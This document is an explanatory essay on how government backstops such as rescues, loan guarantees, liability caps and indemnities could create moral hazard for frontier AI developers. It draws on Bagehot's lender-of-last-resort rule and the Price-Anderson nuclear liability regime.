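# Moral hazard from government backstops for frontier AI developers

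## How a government backstop can change the risks a company takes

Moral hazard is the tendency to take more risk, or less care, when someone else will bear part of the loss. The term comes from insurance, where companies worried that a customer fully insured against fire would keep smoking in bed. Since the 1960s, economists have used it more broadly, without implying dishonesty, for arrangements in which one party chooses a risk and another pays if it turns out badly.

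A backstop is a government commitment to absorb a company's losses beyond what private parties can or will pay. Some backstops rest on a statute or a contract. Others, which economists call implicit guarantees, are rescues that no law promises but that lenders expect and take into account when they set loan terms.

Banks and nuclear power operators have lived with backstops for decades. The question now arises for frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, describes an industry that puts tens of billions of dollars a year into research and development, and whose systems many experts think could soon cause a major catastrophe. (Trout has since joined a start-up that sells insurance against AI risks.)

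Depending on its form, a government backstop may raise a developer's financial risk without affecting its safety risk, or the reverse. Financial risk is the danger that a company borrows and builds too much, so that its lenders, or taxpayers in their place, lose money when revenue falls short. Safety risk is the danger that a company spends too little on preventing harm to others. Either risk can exist without the other. For example, a developer could finance its data centres soundly and still neglect to test its models.

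### Forms of support and whom they protect

In a rescue, the state puts money into a failing firm to keep it operating. Lenders gain most reliably, since a firm that keeps operating usually keeps paying its debts. Shareholders gain only if the terms let them keep their shares.

With a loan guarantee, the state promises to repay the lenders if the borrower cannot. Shareholders get nothing from the guarantee when the company fails, but they benefit earlier because lenders charge less for a guaranteed loan.

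A liability cap legally limits the damages a firm must pay, and victims bear any losses above the limit. Under an indemnity, the state promises to pay claims against the firm. The firm gets the same protection as under a cap, but taxpayers bear the loss and victims are compensated.

Free disaster relief helps victims, but it also helps whoever caused the disaster if the state never bills them for it. Economists call the carelessness that comes from expecting such help "charity hazard". According to Trout, the costs a company can shift to the state in this way include emergency containment work, relief payments to victims, and favourable loans or contracts that help an industry recover. It is uncertain how often governments fail to recover such costs when it is clear who is responsible. Trout briefly examined the 2010 *Deepwater Horizon* oil spill and found little outright charity, though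 the companies responsible did rely on the government's emergency services and funds.

Rescues and loan guarantees act first on financial risk. Caps, indemnities and disaster relief act first on safety risk.

### A financing example

Suppose a firm's project costs 100, of which the owners put in 20 and borrow 80. For simplicity, assume that nobody charges interest and that everyone is risk-neutral, meaning they care only about the average result. The firm can choose a safe plan that pays 110 for certain or a risky plan that pays 160 or 40 with equal odds. The risky plan pays 100 on average, 10 less than the safe plan.

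If lenders see the firm choose the safe plan, they ask for their 80 back, which leaves the owners 30. If they see it choose the risky plan, they expect to recover only 40 half the time, so they must receive 120 the other half to average 80. The owners would then keep 40 in the good outcome and nothing in the bad one, an average of 20, so they choose the safe plan.

Now suppose the state guarantees the loan. The lenders no longer care which plan the firm follows, so they ask for 80 either way. Under the risky plan, the owners keep 80 in the good outcome and nothing in the bad one, an average of 40. The state must pay the lenders the missing 40 half the time, so it expects to pay 20 on average.

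| Plan | Lenders ask for | Owners expect | State expects to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, with or without guarantee | 80 | 30 | 0 |
| Risky, no guarantee | 120 | 20 | 0 |
| Risky, with guarantee | 80 | 40 | 20 |

The owners gain 10 by switching to the risky plan and the state loses 20. The difference of 10 is the value that the worse project destroys. In the bad outcome, the owners lose their entire stake with or without the guarantee. A government therefore doesn't remove the moral hazard by letting shareholders lose everything if it still pays the lenders in full, because the guarantee encourages risk by lowering the price of credit.

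An implicit guarantee can have the same effect even if lenders aren't certain of a rescue. Suppose they would recover only 40 of the 80 they lent after a bad outcome, but think there is a one in two chance that the state will make up the difference. They then expect 60 on average after a bad outcome, so they ask for 100 after a good one, and the owners expect 30 from either plan. If the lenders think a rescue is any more likely than that, the owners expect more from the risky plan, even though the state has promised nothing.

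The example assumes that lenders can see what the firm is doing. If they can't, they could lend 80 expecting the firm to follow the safe plan, and the owners could then switch to the risky one and expect 40 even without a guarantee. Debt alone creates that temptation. Lenders guard against it with inspections and restrictive loan terms, but a full guarantee removes their reason to use either.

The state could restore the discipline by charging for its guarantee. If it charged 20 to guarantee the risky plan and nothing to guarantee the safe one, the owners' expected return from the risky plan would fall to 20, and they would choose the safe plan. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) notes that economists who study banks often assume instead that the government insures deposits at a price that ignores risk, which gives banks a reason to make risky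 loans and regulators a reason to demand more capital. More capital would also help in this example. If the owners put in 40 and borrowed 60, they would expect 50 from either plan even with a full guarantee, so they would gain nothing by choosing the risky one.

### A safety example and the judgment-proof problem

As a second example, suppose a company's product has a 2% chance of causing an accident that does $100 billion of damage to outsiders. A precaution costing $0.5 billion would cut the chance to 1%. The precaution is worthwhile for society because it reduces expected harm by $1 billion.

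The company itself can lose no more than it is worth. If it is worth $20 billion, cutting the chance of losing all of that by one percentage point saves it $0.2 billion on average. If the law caps its liability at $10 billion, the saving falls to $0.1 billion. In both cases the precaution costs the company more than it saves, so owners who look only at money will skip it. They would need to have more than $50 billion at stake for the precaution to save them money.

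So the company worth $20 billion already takes too little care before any government steps in. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof, meaning that it owns too little to pay for the harm it may cause, so the threat of damages does less to deter it. The standard analysis is *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), by the Harvard legal economist Steven Shavell. It begins with a person who has $30,000 and causes $100,000 of harm. That person will treat the accident like one that does $30,000 of harm, because they would lose $30,000 either way.

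In the notation of Shavell's later paper, *x* is the cost of care, *p(x)* the probability of an accident at that level of care, *h* the harm and *y* the injurer's assets. The socially best level of care minimises *x + p(x)h*, but the injurer minimises *x + p(x)min(y, h)*, where min(*y*, *h*) is the smaller of the two. When *y* is below *h*, extra care saves the injurer less than it saves society, so the injurer takes too little. A liability cap adds a third quantity to the minimum, and it reduces what the firm would pay only if it is below both the harm and the firm's assets. A $30 billion cap would not change what a company with $20 billion in assets would pay.

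Shavell distinguishes two results of this gap, too little care in an activity and too much of the activity itself. As an example of the second, an electric utility with assets of $100 million may build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, when it would have built something else if it had to pay for all the damage. The example above also shows the second result. Without the precaution, the product carries an expected harm of $2 billion, of which the company counts only $0.4 billion. It will launch the product for a profit of $1 billion, although the launch costs society $1.5 billion even with the precaution.

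A company's incentive to take the precaution also depends on the legal rule. The figures so far assume strict liability, under which the company pays for any accident it causes. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it failed to take proper care, so taking the precaution frees it from liability. Shavell shows that this strengthens the incentive. In the example, a company would take the precaution once it had $25 billion at stake, half as much as under strict liability, though the company worth $20 billion still would not.

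Economists have found exceptions to the theory. A nearly insolvent firm that spends money on safety is using money it would otherwise hand over to victims after an accident. Safety therefore effectively costs the firm less, and in principle it could even take too much care. Shavell points out that this effect shrinks as accidents become less likely, so it offers little reassurance about rare catastrophes. Trout reports that empirical studies of environmental damage strongly support the theory's basic prediction.

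Whether an AI developer is judgment-proof (unable to pay the damages it owes) depends on the size of the accident. Trout tested developers against a bill of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers will cover for one company, and concluded from 2025 figures that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay it but many start-ups could not. A start-up's valuation is a poor guide to whether it could pay, because much of that value lies in software and in staff who are free to leave, and both may lose their value just when victims need compensation. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) adds that a collapse in investor confidence could also make a developer insolvent. Financial risk then increases safety risk, because a company that has borrowed too much has less to lose from hurting someone.

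### Why a promise not to rescue is hard to believe

A government might try to discourage this risk-taking by announcing that it will never rescue anyone. Few lenders would believe it because of a problem known as time inconsistency, in which the best policy to announce in advance is no longer the best one to carry out when a company needs rescuing.

In the financing example, the risky plan's bad outcome leaves the lenders short by 40. Suppose that their loss would spread to suppliers and other borrowers and cost the economy 60. Once the bad outcome occurs, the government does better to pay the 40. If everybody had believed before the loan that the government would refuse to pay, the owners would have kept to the safe plan, and neither cost would have arisen. But by the time of the crisis, the firm has already borrowed and acted, so refusing can no longer change what it did. A firm is called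 "too big to fail" when its collapse would do so much damage that people expect the state to prevent it.

The idea goes back to *Rules Rather than Discretion*, a 1977 paper by the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott. The paper describes a flood plain where it would be better if nobody built houses. If people knew that the government would never build dams and levees there, they would stay away. But they know that once enough houses stand there, protecting them will be the sensible thing to do. So they build houses, and the army engineers then build the levees.

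In a two-period version of the argument, people make choices in the first period partly by guessing what policy will be in the second. A government that waits until the second period to decide takes those choices as fixed and picks the best response to them. It leaves out how people's expectations of that response shaped their choices. Kydland and Prescott assume that the government has good aims and looks ahead correctly at every step, yet it still gets a worse result by waiting.

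In *Rules vs. Discretion*, a short essay for the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, Buol and Vaughan (2003) discuss what could make a government's refusal to help believable. A binding rule would, such as a constitutional amendment against flood relief. A milder rule might limit relief to 10% of a property's value before the flood. Officials with enough independence from politics, or a reputation for keeping their word, might be believed without a rule. Buol and Vaughan apply the same reasoning to banks. If supervisors only say that they will close any bank whose capital falls below 5% of its assets, bankers will expect leniency and let their capital fall, whereas an automatic trigger would lead them to keep it above 5%.

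The essay concedes that rules have drawbacks. A flat ban on relief, for example, also denies help to people whose river had hardly ever flooded before. This objection is stronger for AI, where nobody can list the possible disasters in advance, and it makes a total ban on help for AI developers or their victims even less credible. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), an earlier paper by Trout, assumes that governments cannot credibly refuse to save a critical sector or to help the victims of a major disaster. It also notes that the state is judgment-proof too when the threat is to human existence.

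### Why owners may be careful anyway

Both examples leave out things that owners care about, most importantly future profit. Suppose the firm in the financing example can expect later profits worth *V* today if it survives. The safe plan now gives the owners 30 + *V*. With the guarantee, the risky plan gives them 40 plus half of *V*, since the firm fails half the time. They prefer the safe plan once *V* exceeds 20. The prospect of losing *V* still restrains the owners if the guarantee pays the lenders and lets the firm fail, but not if a rescue keeps the firm alive with its old owners in place.

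Future profits can also give the owners a reason to invest in safety. If the $20 billion in the accident example counts only what the company owns today, and bankruptcy would also wipe out $30 billion of future profits, the owners would stand to lose $50 billion, the amount at which the precaution breaks even. A $10 billion cap weakens this incentive too, because the company pays, survives, and keeps whatever future profits the accident has not destroyed.

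Trout draws on a model by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric, in which a firm's level of care depends on what it fears most. A firm that mainly fears a ruinous damages award may take more care than society needs. One that mainly fears running out of money sees safety spending as a step towards bankruptcy, so it takes even less care than the basic judgment-proof argument predicts. Trout puts AI start-ups in the second group because, for many of them, falling behind competitors is a more immediate danger than a rare accident. If that is right, the prospect of future profits restrains an established company such as Google much more than it restrains a start-up that is quickly spending its investors' cash.

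Reputation gives companies the strongest incentive to fix faults that customers can see. A chatbot that invents facts loses business, so developers work hard on the problem without pressure from the courts. Protection against a catastrophe that has never happened wins few customers. A catastrophe would also damage the whole industry's reputation, as the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 did in American nuclear power, so each company is tempted to let its rivals spend the money to protect it. Fear of a public backlash still restrains companies somewhat, because owners who expect a disaster to bring harsh regulation have less reason to count on a bailout.

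The personal motives of founders and managers also affect how much risk a company takes. Trout asks readers to imagine that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI had to keep $20 billion in cash ready for accidents, and doubts that either man would behave much differently. This is a guess about two people, but if it is right, neither a backstop nor the threat of damages would do much to change the risks such founders take. Some founders believe that winning the race to build human-level AI will decide humanity's future, a belief that can justify almost any risk. Hired managers often stay only a few years and answer for quarterly earnings, so they have little reason to spend money on preventing an accident that may never happen. Shavell observes that criminal penalties can deter such people where damages cannot, because a manager whose company could never pay the damages still fears prison.

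Lenders have fewer reasons than founders to want a developer to be careful. A fund that holds the developer's bonds doesn't have a founder's pride in the company or a share in its later profits. Once the state guarantees the bonds, the fund has little reason to ask how the developer spends the money.

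## 1873: Bagehot's rule for lending in a panic

A government that cannot credibly refuse all help can still set terms for it. The best-known terms come from banking. In *Lombard Street* (1873), Walter Bagehot, the editor of *The Economist*, set out how the Bank of England should act as lender of last resort, the body that lends in a panic when no one else will. The Bank was then a private company with shareholders, but it held almost all the country's spare cash.

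Bagehot gave two rules. The Bank of England should lend only at a very high rate of interest, and at that rate it should lend as much as the public asked for, on all good security. Later writers have usually restated these as three rules: lend freely, at a high rate, and on security that is good in ordinary times.

The words "in ordinary times" matter because a panic makes even good assets hard to sell. Victorian trade relied on bills of exchange, written promises to pay a fixed sum after, say, three months. A merchant who needed the money sooner would sell the bill to a bank or dealer for slightly less than its face value. In a panic, banks and dealers stopped buying. At the worst point of 1866, Bagehot wrote, nobody could borrow £50,000 of new money except at the Bank of England, even by pledging British government bonds. If the Bank then turned away someone with good security, the news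 would spread within half an hour and make the panic worse.

### Thornton and the fall of Overend, Gurney

The worry that such lending would make banks careless is older than Bagehot's book. Humphrey, in *Lender of Last Resort* (1989), traces it to Henry Thornton, a banker and member of Parliament, who wrote in 1802 that if the Bank relieved every distress that rash country banks brought on themselves, it "might encourage their improvidence". Thornton wanted relief to come slowly enough that bad managers suffered for their mistakes, but not so slowly that everyone else did too. He also foresaw the argument that a firm is too big to fail, warning that every distressed person "whose affairs are large" would plead the general interest, however badly he had run his business.

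Overend, Gurney was the most trusted private firm in England, according to Bagehot. It was a bill broker, a dealer that took in banks' spare cash and invested it in bills. In the panic of 1857 it borrowed heavily from the Bank of England, which afterwards told the brokers not to expect such loans again. Bank Underground's *Unto us a lender of last resort is born* (2016), a post on a blog by Bank of England staff, describes what followed. Overend and its allies tried unsuccessfully to force the Bank to reverse this policy by withdrawing their deposits together. The brokers then had to keep larger reserves, which cut their profits and may have pushed Overend into riskier lending. If so, losing its backstop made the firm take more risk, at least for a time.

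Many of those loans went bad. On 9 May 1866 Overend asked for help, and the Bank refused because it judged the firm insolvent, according to the Bank of England's *The demise of Overend Gurney*. In *The Crisis of 1866*, the economic historians Marc Flandreau and Stefano Ugolini give the narrower reason that the bills Overend offered did not meet the Bank's usual standards. The firm stopped payment on the afternoon of 10 May, and a general panic followed.

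The Bank lent to almost everyone else. It had £5.8 million in reserve before the failure, advanced £13 million in the next few days, and lent £45 million within three months. The government made this possible by suspending the legal limit on how many notes the Bank could issue.

Bagehot approved, and wanted the Bank to promise publicly that it would do the same next time. Thomson Hankey, a director of the Bank, called this the "most mischievous doctrine ever broached" in British banking, because it invited bankers to tie up their own cash and count on the Bank's. Bagehot partly conceded the point. He would have preferred a system of many banks that each kept a reserve, but thought it too late to build one. The other London banks already kept far too little cash to meet a panic, so someone had to lend to them.

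### What the high rate was for

Bagehot wanted the high rate to act as "a heavy fine on unreasonable timidity", so that nobody borrowed "out of idle precaution" without paying for it, and to protect the Bank's reserve. He gave a related reason in an earlier chapter of *Lombard Street*. Panics at home often came when gold was flowing abroad, and a high rate drew gold back. He meant the fine for frightened people who did not need the money, and he did not mention firms that had lent recklessly.

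*Bagehot for Beginners* (Bignon, Flandreau and Ugolini, 2012) points out that Bagehot did not use the word "penalty" either. The paper interprets the high rate as a charge on healthy banks that hoarded cash when they should have been lending it to one another. The Bank of England paid no interest on deposits, so the higher its lending rate, the more a bank gave up by leaving cash idle there. The economist Antoine Martin, writing for Econlib, sees the high rate as a way of rationing gold, because banks unlikely to need cash would stay away and leave more for those that did. He notes that Thornton never mentioned a high rate, and suggests that this was because the Bank did not have to redeem its notes in gold when Thornton wrote.

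Humphrey disagrees. He thinks a penalty rate gave banks a reason to look for money elsewhere first and to manage their cash better, and that Thornton and Bagehot expected their rules as a whole to limit moral hazard. He also thinks the rate could test a borrower's soundness, since a bank that accepts the Bank of England's high rate has probably failed to borrow more cheaply in the market. Bagehot did not state this test himself, but Humphrey says his analysis implies it.

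Bagehot's text supports Bignon and Martin's reading of what he intended. Whatever his intent, a bank that knows it will pay a high rate for emergency loans has some reason to avoid needing them.

### How the rule restrains risk-taking

The high interest rate was probably the weakest restraint. In 1866 the Bank of England offered loans on government securities at 10% a year. At that rate, borrowing £1 million for a month cost about £8,300, a small sum for a bank that would otherwise fail.

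Refusal was much harsher, because it left a firm without good security to face its creditors alone. Bagehot wrote that "no advances indeed need be made by which the Bank will ultimately lose", and he was confident that refusing such firms would not deepen a panic, since the "unsound" were "a feeble minority". That is hard to reconcile with 1866, when the refusal of a single large firm set off the panic, so the rule works best when the bad firms are small.

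Demanding good security also left most of the risk with borrowers. Anyone who sold a bill to the Bank remained liable if the original debtor didn't pay, and the Bank kept a credit limit for each customer. Bignon and colleagues tested whether easier emergency lending had made borrowers careless. They found in the Bank's archives that it rejected 16% of the bills offered at the height of the 1847 crisis, 7% in 1857 and 3.5% in 1866. Over the same period, its bad debts shrank almost to nothing. They conclude that the Bank could lend more freely without encouraging recklessness because it had become stricter about security.

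But their figures measure the Bank's own losses, and a lender that demands better security will lose less even if its borrowers are taking bigger risks with other people's money. The Bank also never fully adopted Bagehot's policy of promising help in advance. Schneider, in *The Bank of England and the Crisis of 1866*, finds that its governors deliberately left the market uncertain about help in future crises, and credits this with limiting moral hazard. London's money market had no other serious disruption until 2007, but we can't infer from this how bankers would have behaved under an open promise.

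### Modern objections

Bagehot assumed that the Bank could tell a sound firm that was short of cash from one that was bankrupt. Goodhart (1999), in *Myths about the lender of last resort*, calls this a myth. Goodhart and Lastra (2023), in *Lender of Last Resort and Moral Hazard*, explain that a bank usually runs short of cash because other banks already doubt its solvency. Its solvency may depend on what markets do next, or on luck. They write that nobody will ever know whether the investment bank Lehman Brothers could have recovered if the Federal Reserve had lent to it in September 2008.

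The usual reply is that the central bank can judge the collateral instead of the firm. Goodhart and Lastra insist on collateral for every loan, and on lending less than the collateral is worth. They also want banks to place good assets with the central bank before any crisis, so it has time to examine them. This protects the central bank, but it doesn't help when a firm whose failure would be dangerous is about to fail and has no good assets left to pledge. *History as an antidote to misunderstandings about the lender of last resort* (Calomiris, 2016) lists the belief that secured lending is always enough as a common error.

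A high rate can also harm the borrower, because paying it reveals that the borrower is desperate. In 2007 depositors queued to empty their accounts at Northern Rock, a British mortgage bank, after learning that the Bank of England was supporting it. Banks that fear such a run put off asking for help until it is too late. The economist Willem Buiter replies that borrowers will have to accept the stigma. Goodhart and Lastra disagree and propose a grace period. A loan repaid within about a month would cost barely more than one from another bank and would stay secret. After that the rate would rise by perhaps one percentage point, and the loan would become public after a month or two. If that still left too much moral hazard, they would make the executives responsible bear more of the losses.

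Some central banks have dropped the high rate altogether. After the attacks of 11 September 2001 damaged the communications systems that banks used to lend to one another, the Federal Reserve supplied huge sums at very low rates. Martin defends this by arguing that a central bank that can create money has no gold to run out of, so the main reason for Bagehot's high rate no longer applies. Bignon and colleagues argue that cheap loans have a drawback, because banks that can borrow easily from the central bank and also earn interest on cash left there have little reason to resume lending to one another.

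### What an AI developer could offer as security

Bagehot would not have refused to lend to an AI developer just because it is not a bank. He wanted the Bank of England to lend to merchants as well as bankers, and thought railway bonds as good a security as a merchant's bill. Lacker (2024), in *Last-Resort Lending*, interprets the tradition more narrowly, arguing that Thornton and Bagehot wanted to get more money into circulation during a panic and had no interest in helping particular companies. On that reading, a developer's collapse matters to a central bank only if it sets off a wider scramble for cash. Even then, the central bank could supply the cash by buying government bonds, without lending to the developer.

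A public lender that decided to help the developer directly would probably look first at its chips, which lenders already accept as collateral. *How the GPU Became Collateral* (2026), by the venture capital firm Wing, counts more than $20 billion of announced chip-backed loans. *Collateralized Chip Obligations (CCOs)*, by the newsletter writer Les Barclays, gives an example of how little such a loan raises. An Nvidia H100 chip costs $35,000 to $40,000 new but brings only $20,000 to $25,000 in an orderly sale that takes one to three months. Lenders typically advance 50–60% of that lower value, so a company that paid at least $3.5 billion for 100,000 chips could borrow at most $1.5 billion against them. The example also assumes that chips lose 20–30% of their value each year, and at 30% half their value is gone within two years.

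Those are boom prices. Bagehot could recommend lending against collateral at its ordinary value because he expected that value to return after the panic. A crisis at a large AI developer would probably begin with doubts about whether AI will ever earn enough to pay for the chips. If those doubts proved right, the chips' old price would not return. Friedman, in *How GPUs Became the Newest Financial Asset*, contrasts chips with a Boeing 737, which lenders can finance easily after decades of aircraft leasing. Chips may be obsolete before a loan against them falls due.

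Long contracts with customers look more promising as collateral, because they already support much of this borrowing. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, pays 2.25 percentage points above a benchmark interest rate when its customer is one of the largest cloud companies. It pays 4.5 to 5.5 points above the benchmark on much the same hardware when the customer is weaker, according to Wing. The lenders are therefore relying mainly on the customer's promise to pay.

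In many such contracts, though, the AI developer is the customer. Its commitment to rent computing power for years is a debt, which it cannot pledge as collateral. It could pledge the payments its own customers owe under signed contracts, but these may be worth much less if the customers expect the service to stop. The developer's failure would also reduce the value of the collateral behind its suppliers' loans.

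That leaves the model weights, the numbers a model learns during training. Much of the developer's spending goes into producing them, but they make poor collateral. Companies rarely sell the weights of their best models, so a lender has few prices to go by, and a rival's next model can make the weights nearly worthless. If someone steals a copy, the lender can no longer offer a buyer exclusive use. A forced sale would also create a safety risk, since the highest bidder might be careless or hostile.

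### Valuing the security and setting the rate

In 1866 the Bank of England could lend £13 million in a few days because it dealt in bills all the time and knew the names on them. No public lender has comparable experience with AI assets. Barkr's *GPU Resale vs Rental* (2026) describes the risk in asset values as "still largely an enigma" to lenders, though Barkr sells valuations and so has an interest in that view. Even the working life of a chip is in dispute. Weiss Ratings' *AI's Buildout Has a Collateral Problem* reports that the investor Michael Burry has accused the largest cloud companies of understating depreciation by about $176 billion between 2026 and 2028.

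A public lender could inspect and value a developer's assets in advance, as Goodhart and Lastra suggest for banks. That would solve part of the problem, but it could also create an implicit guarantee, because private lenders might infer that the state was preparing to help.

The lender would also need to know the normal rate before it could charge a high one. Wing reports that chip-backed loans cost about 14% in 2023, and that by 2026 the best of them cost 2.25 points over the benchmark. With the benchmark at its March 2026 level of 3.65%, that is about 6%. Les Barclays gives a range of roughly 7.5% to 12% for the same year. An emergency rate of 10% would therefore be well above the market rate for some borrowers and below it for others. And if private lenders already expect a rescue, a public loan priced a little above theirs would still be cheap.

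Bagehot's rule applies only in part to AI developers. A public lender can require collateral, lend well below its value, and refuse a developer that has none. But it can't rely on pre-crisis prices for chips, value model weights in a few days, or find a dependable normal interest rate. The rule also doesn't address safety risk, because a developer with good collateral would qualify for a loan however little it spent on testing its models.

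In 1866 the Bank of England refused to lend to Overend, which was failing, but lent to sound firms around it. This is the easiest part of the precedent to copy. If an AI developer collapsed, the central bank could lend to banks and, where the law allowed, to suppliers with good assets of their own, while the developer's owners and creditors took their losses. But those loans would not ensure that the developer's model kept running, and a hospital or bank that had built its systems around the model would need it to. Overend's customers could take their bills to the Bank of England the next morning.

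## 1957 to today: the Price-Anderson Act and the nuclear liability cap

Bagehot's rule deals with financial risk, while the longest American experience with a backstop for safety risk comes from nuclear power. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits what the industry must pay the public after a reactor accident, and it originally combined this cap with a federal indemnity. Several writers have proposed copying the Act for AI developers.

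### Why the industry asked for a limit

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened nuclear power to private companies, but insurers could offer only $60 million of cover for an accident. In 1957 the Atomic Energy Commission, then the government's nuclear agency, estimated the harm a meltdown near a major city might cause. According to the reference publisher EBSCO, the worst case was 3,400 immediate deaths, 43,000 serious injuries and about $7 billion in property damage, more than a hundred times the available insurance.

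Utilities and reactor manufacturers told Congress that they would probably stay out of the nuclear business unless the law limited their liability. *SECY-21-0072* (Hanson, 2021) cites such testimony from General Electric in 1957 and from industry groups at later renewals of the act. Christopher Hanson chaired the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, and the document is his edited copy of its draft report to Congress. The witnesses had an interest in getting the limit, but their fear of liability was plausible. General Electric had substantial assets that a court could take to pay damages, and it could have lost its other businesses because of one accident.

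The Act required operators to buy the full $60 million of private insurance available. The government promised to pay the next $500 million, and nobody owed victims anything beyond the total of $560 million (about $5 billion in 2019 dollars). Congress meant the arrangement to help a new industry get started, and gave the government only ten years to offer indemnities to new plants.

Operators paid for the indemnity with an annual fee of $30 per thousand kilowatts of a reactor's thermal capacity, or about $90,000 for a large one. At that price, the government would have broken even with about a 1 in 5,600 chance each year of paying out the full $500 million. The fee may not have been too low, but it depended on a reactor's size, not its safety, so a careful operator paid as much as a careless one with the same reactor.

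### How victims make a claim

The Act channels all claims to the operator, whose insurance also protects anyone else who might be legally responsible, including the companies that designed the plant or supplied its parts. Victims therefore need to sue only one company and don't have to work out whether a faulty valve or a tired technician caused the accident. But a supplier whose valve failed would not have to pay them, so its reasons to be careful must come from its contracts, its reputation and the regulator.

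In 1966, when many states still required victims of a nuclear accident to prove fault, Congress added a waiver of defences. After what the Act calls an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", victims now need to show only that they suffered harm, how much it cost them, and that the released radiation caused it. *Preparing for the Improbable* (Dubin and Rothwell, 1987) lists the thresholds for such an event, which include off-site damage of $5 million or radiation that kills or hospitalises five people within 30 days. State law governs smaller accidents.

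The industry accepted liability without fault in return for a cap on the amount. This trade is good for victims of moderate accidents, though it remains difficult to prove that radiation caused a cancer that appears many years later. It is less good for deterrence, because liability without fault removes the extra reason for care that a negligence rule provides.

### From federal indemnity to industry pool

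Congress began to reduce the government's share in 1965 by having each extra dollar of private insurance replace a dollar of government indemnity. In 1975 it made a larger change by adding the retrospective premium, a payment of up to $5 million per reactor that all operators owe only after one of them has an accident. When the NRC licensed the 80th large reactor in November 1982, these premiums could raise $400 million. Together with $160 million of private insurance, that equalled the $560 million limit, which ended the indemnity for large reactors before the government had ever had to pay a claim under it.

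The $560 million limit had not changed since 1957, and inflation had cut its value by about 70%. Congress had recognised in 1975 that the limit might not be enough and promised to "take whatever action is deemed necessary" to protect the public after a larger accident, but it did not name a sum.

Committees in both houses were debating the Act's renewal during the week of the Chernobyl disaster in 1986. Some members wanted to abolish the liability limit, and Dubin and Rothwell describe bills that would have made the industry pay for all damage. Congress instead raised the limit to about $7 billion in 1988, mostly by increasing the retrospective premium to $63 million per reactor. In 2005 it raised the premium to $95.8 million and extended the Act to 2025.

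In 2021 the NRC recommended that Congress extend the Price-Anderson Act by only ten years, rather than the usual twenty, because new reactor designs were on the way (law firm Morgan Lewis, *NRC Concludes No Major Congressional Changes Necessary to Price-Anderson Act*, 2021). Congress instead extended it by forty years, through an appropriations act of March 2024 that moved the expiry date to 31 December 2065. The Act, passed in 1957 as a ten-year measure, is now due to last 108 years. Morgan Lewis's *Congress Gives 40-Year Extension for Price-Anderson Nuclear Liability Framework* describes the 2024 change as one of "a single number". Some accounts wrongly credit the extension to the ADVANCE Act, which the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Energy* (2026) lists as a separate law of July 2024.

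### Who would pay today

The current figures come from the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) and apply to damage to the public from an accident at one large reactor.

| Damage | Who pays |
|---|---|
| First $500 million | The site's private insurers |
| Next $15 billion | The owners of all 95 reactors in the pool, up to $158 million per reactor |
| Next $0.8 billion | The same owners, through a 5% surcharge |
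| Above about $16.3 billion | Nobody, unless Congress acts |

Private insurance for a site costs about $1.5 million a year on average, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. Owners pay no retrospective premiums until an accident happens, and then at most $24.7 million a year per reactor, so collecting the full amount would take more than six years.

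The state still supports this pool in ways the table leaves out. The law, as reprinted in the Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works' *Senate Report 109-99* (2005), lets the NRC guarantee the premium of an owner who cannot pay on time and take a claim on the plant in return. If victims need money faster than the premiums come in, the NRC can ask Congress to advance it. Owners later repay the advance at roughly the government's own borrowing rate, not the high rate Bagehot recommended.

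The pool could easily be too small. According to Hanson's draft, the off-site cost of the most severe accidents ranges from $6 billion to $57 billion in operators' own studies. Estimates of the damage from the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan range from more than $90 billion to more than $200 billion. That disaster involved three reactors, and the Congressional Research Service calculates that liability for a similar American one would be capped at $47.8 billion, because each reactor's accident would trigger a separate round of premiums.

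If damages exceed the limit, the law commits Congress to review the accident and consider compensation. The Congressional Budget Office noted in the 2005 Senate report that no federal payment would be automatic, and that Congress could charge the industry again instead. Operators can't be sure taxpayers would pay, but the prospect of federal help still creates some charity hazard.

The old indemnity also still applies to reactors of less than 100 megawatts, including some of the newest designs. NuScale's planned plants would have up to six 77-megawatt reactors each. Under current rules, one private policy of at most $74 million would cover all six, and the government would pay any further damages up to the original limit of $560 million.

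### Estimates of the hidden subsidy

A liability cap saves operators the cost of insuring against damage above it. Economists count that saving as a subsidy even if no accident ever happens, just as a driver gains when someone else pays for her car insurance. To measure the subsidy, they need to know how often very large accidents occur, and there have been too few to estimate that reliably.

Dubin and Rothwell (1990), in *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*, used insurance premiums to estimate the subsidy. They assumed that the likelihood of an accident falls with its size along a log-logistic curve. They fitted the curve to the premium for the first $160 million of cover and the NRC's estimate of how likely a worst-case accident was. They took the expected damage above the cap as the subsidy, which they put at $60 million per reactor per year before 1982 and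 $22 million after the 1988 changes.

Heyes and Liston-Heyes (1998), in a comment with the same title, found that this method had misread the insurance contracts. Dubin and Rothwell assumed that insurers paid only for accidents costing less than $160 million in total. In fact insurers pay the first $160 million of any accident, however large. If *f(q)* is the yearly likelihood of an accident that costs *q* million dollars, the corrected condition is

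∫ min(*q*, 160) *f(q)* d*q* = 0.28

where 0.28 is the insurers' expected payout in millions of dollars per reactor-year. The second condition sets the chance of an accident costing over $10 billion at 0.8 in a million per reactor-year. Since large accidents now account for part of the premium, a lower overall frequency of accidents is enough to explain it. The subsidy shrinks to $13.3 million before the changes and $2.3 million after them, as Heyes and Liston-Heyes report in *Capping Environmental Liability* (2000).

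The Congressional Budget Office's *Results and Implications of the Analysis*, a chapter of a 2008 study of nuclear power's costs, used engineering studies instead of premiums to arrive at about $600,000 per reactor per year, less than 1% of the cost of electricity from a new plant. Its arithmetic is hard to follow. It cites an accident that does $500 billion of damage three times in every 100 million years, which works out at only $15,000 a year. The rest may come from smaller accidents that the chapter does not list, or the calculation may contain a mistake.

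| Estimate | Basis | Subsidy per reactor-year, $560 million cap | Subsidy per reactor-year, cap of $7–10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Insurance premiums | $60 million | $22 million |
| 1998 | Premiums, contracts reread | $13.3 million | $2.3 million |
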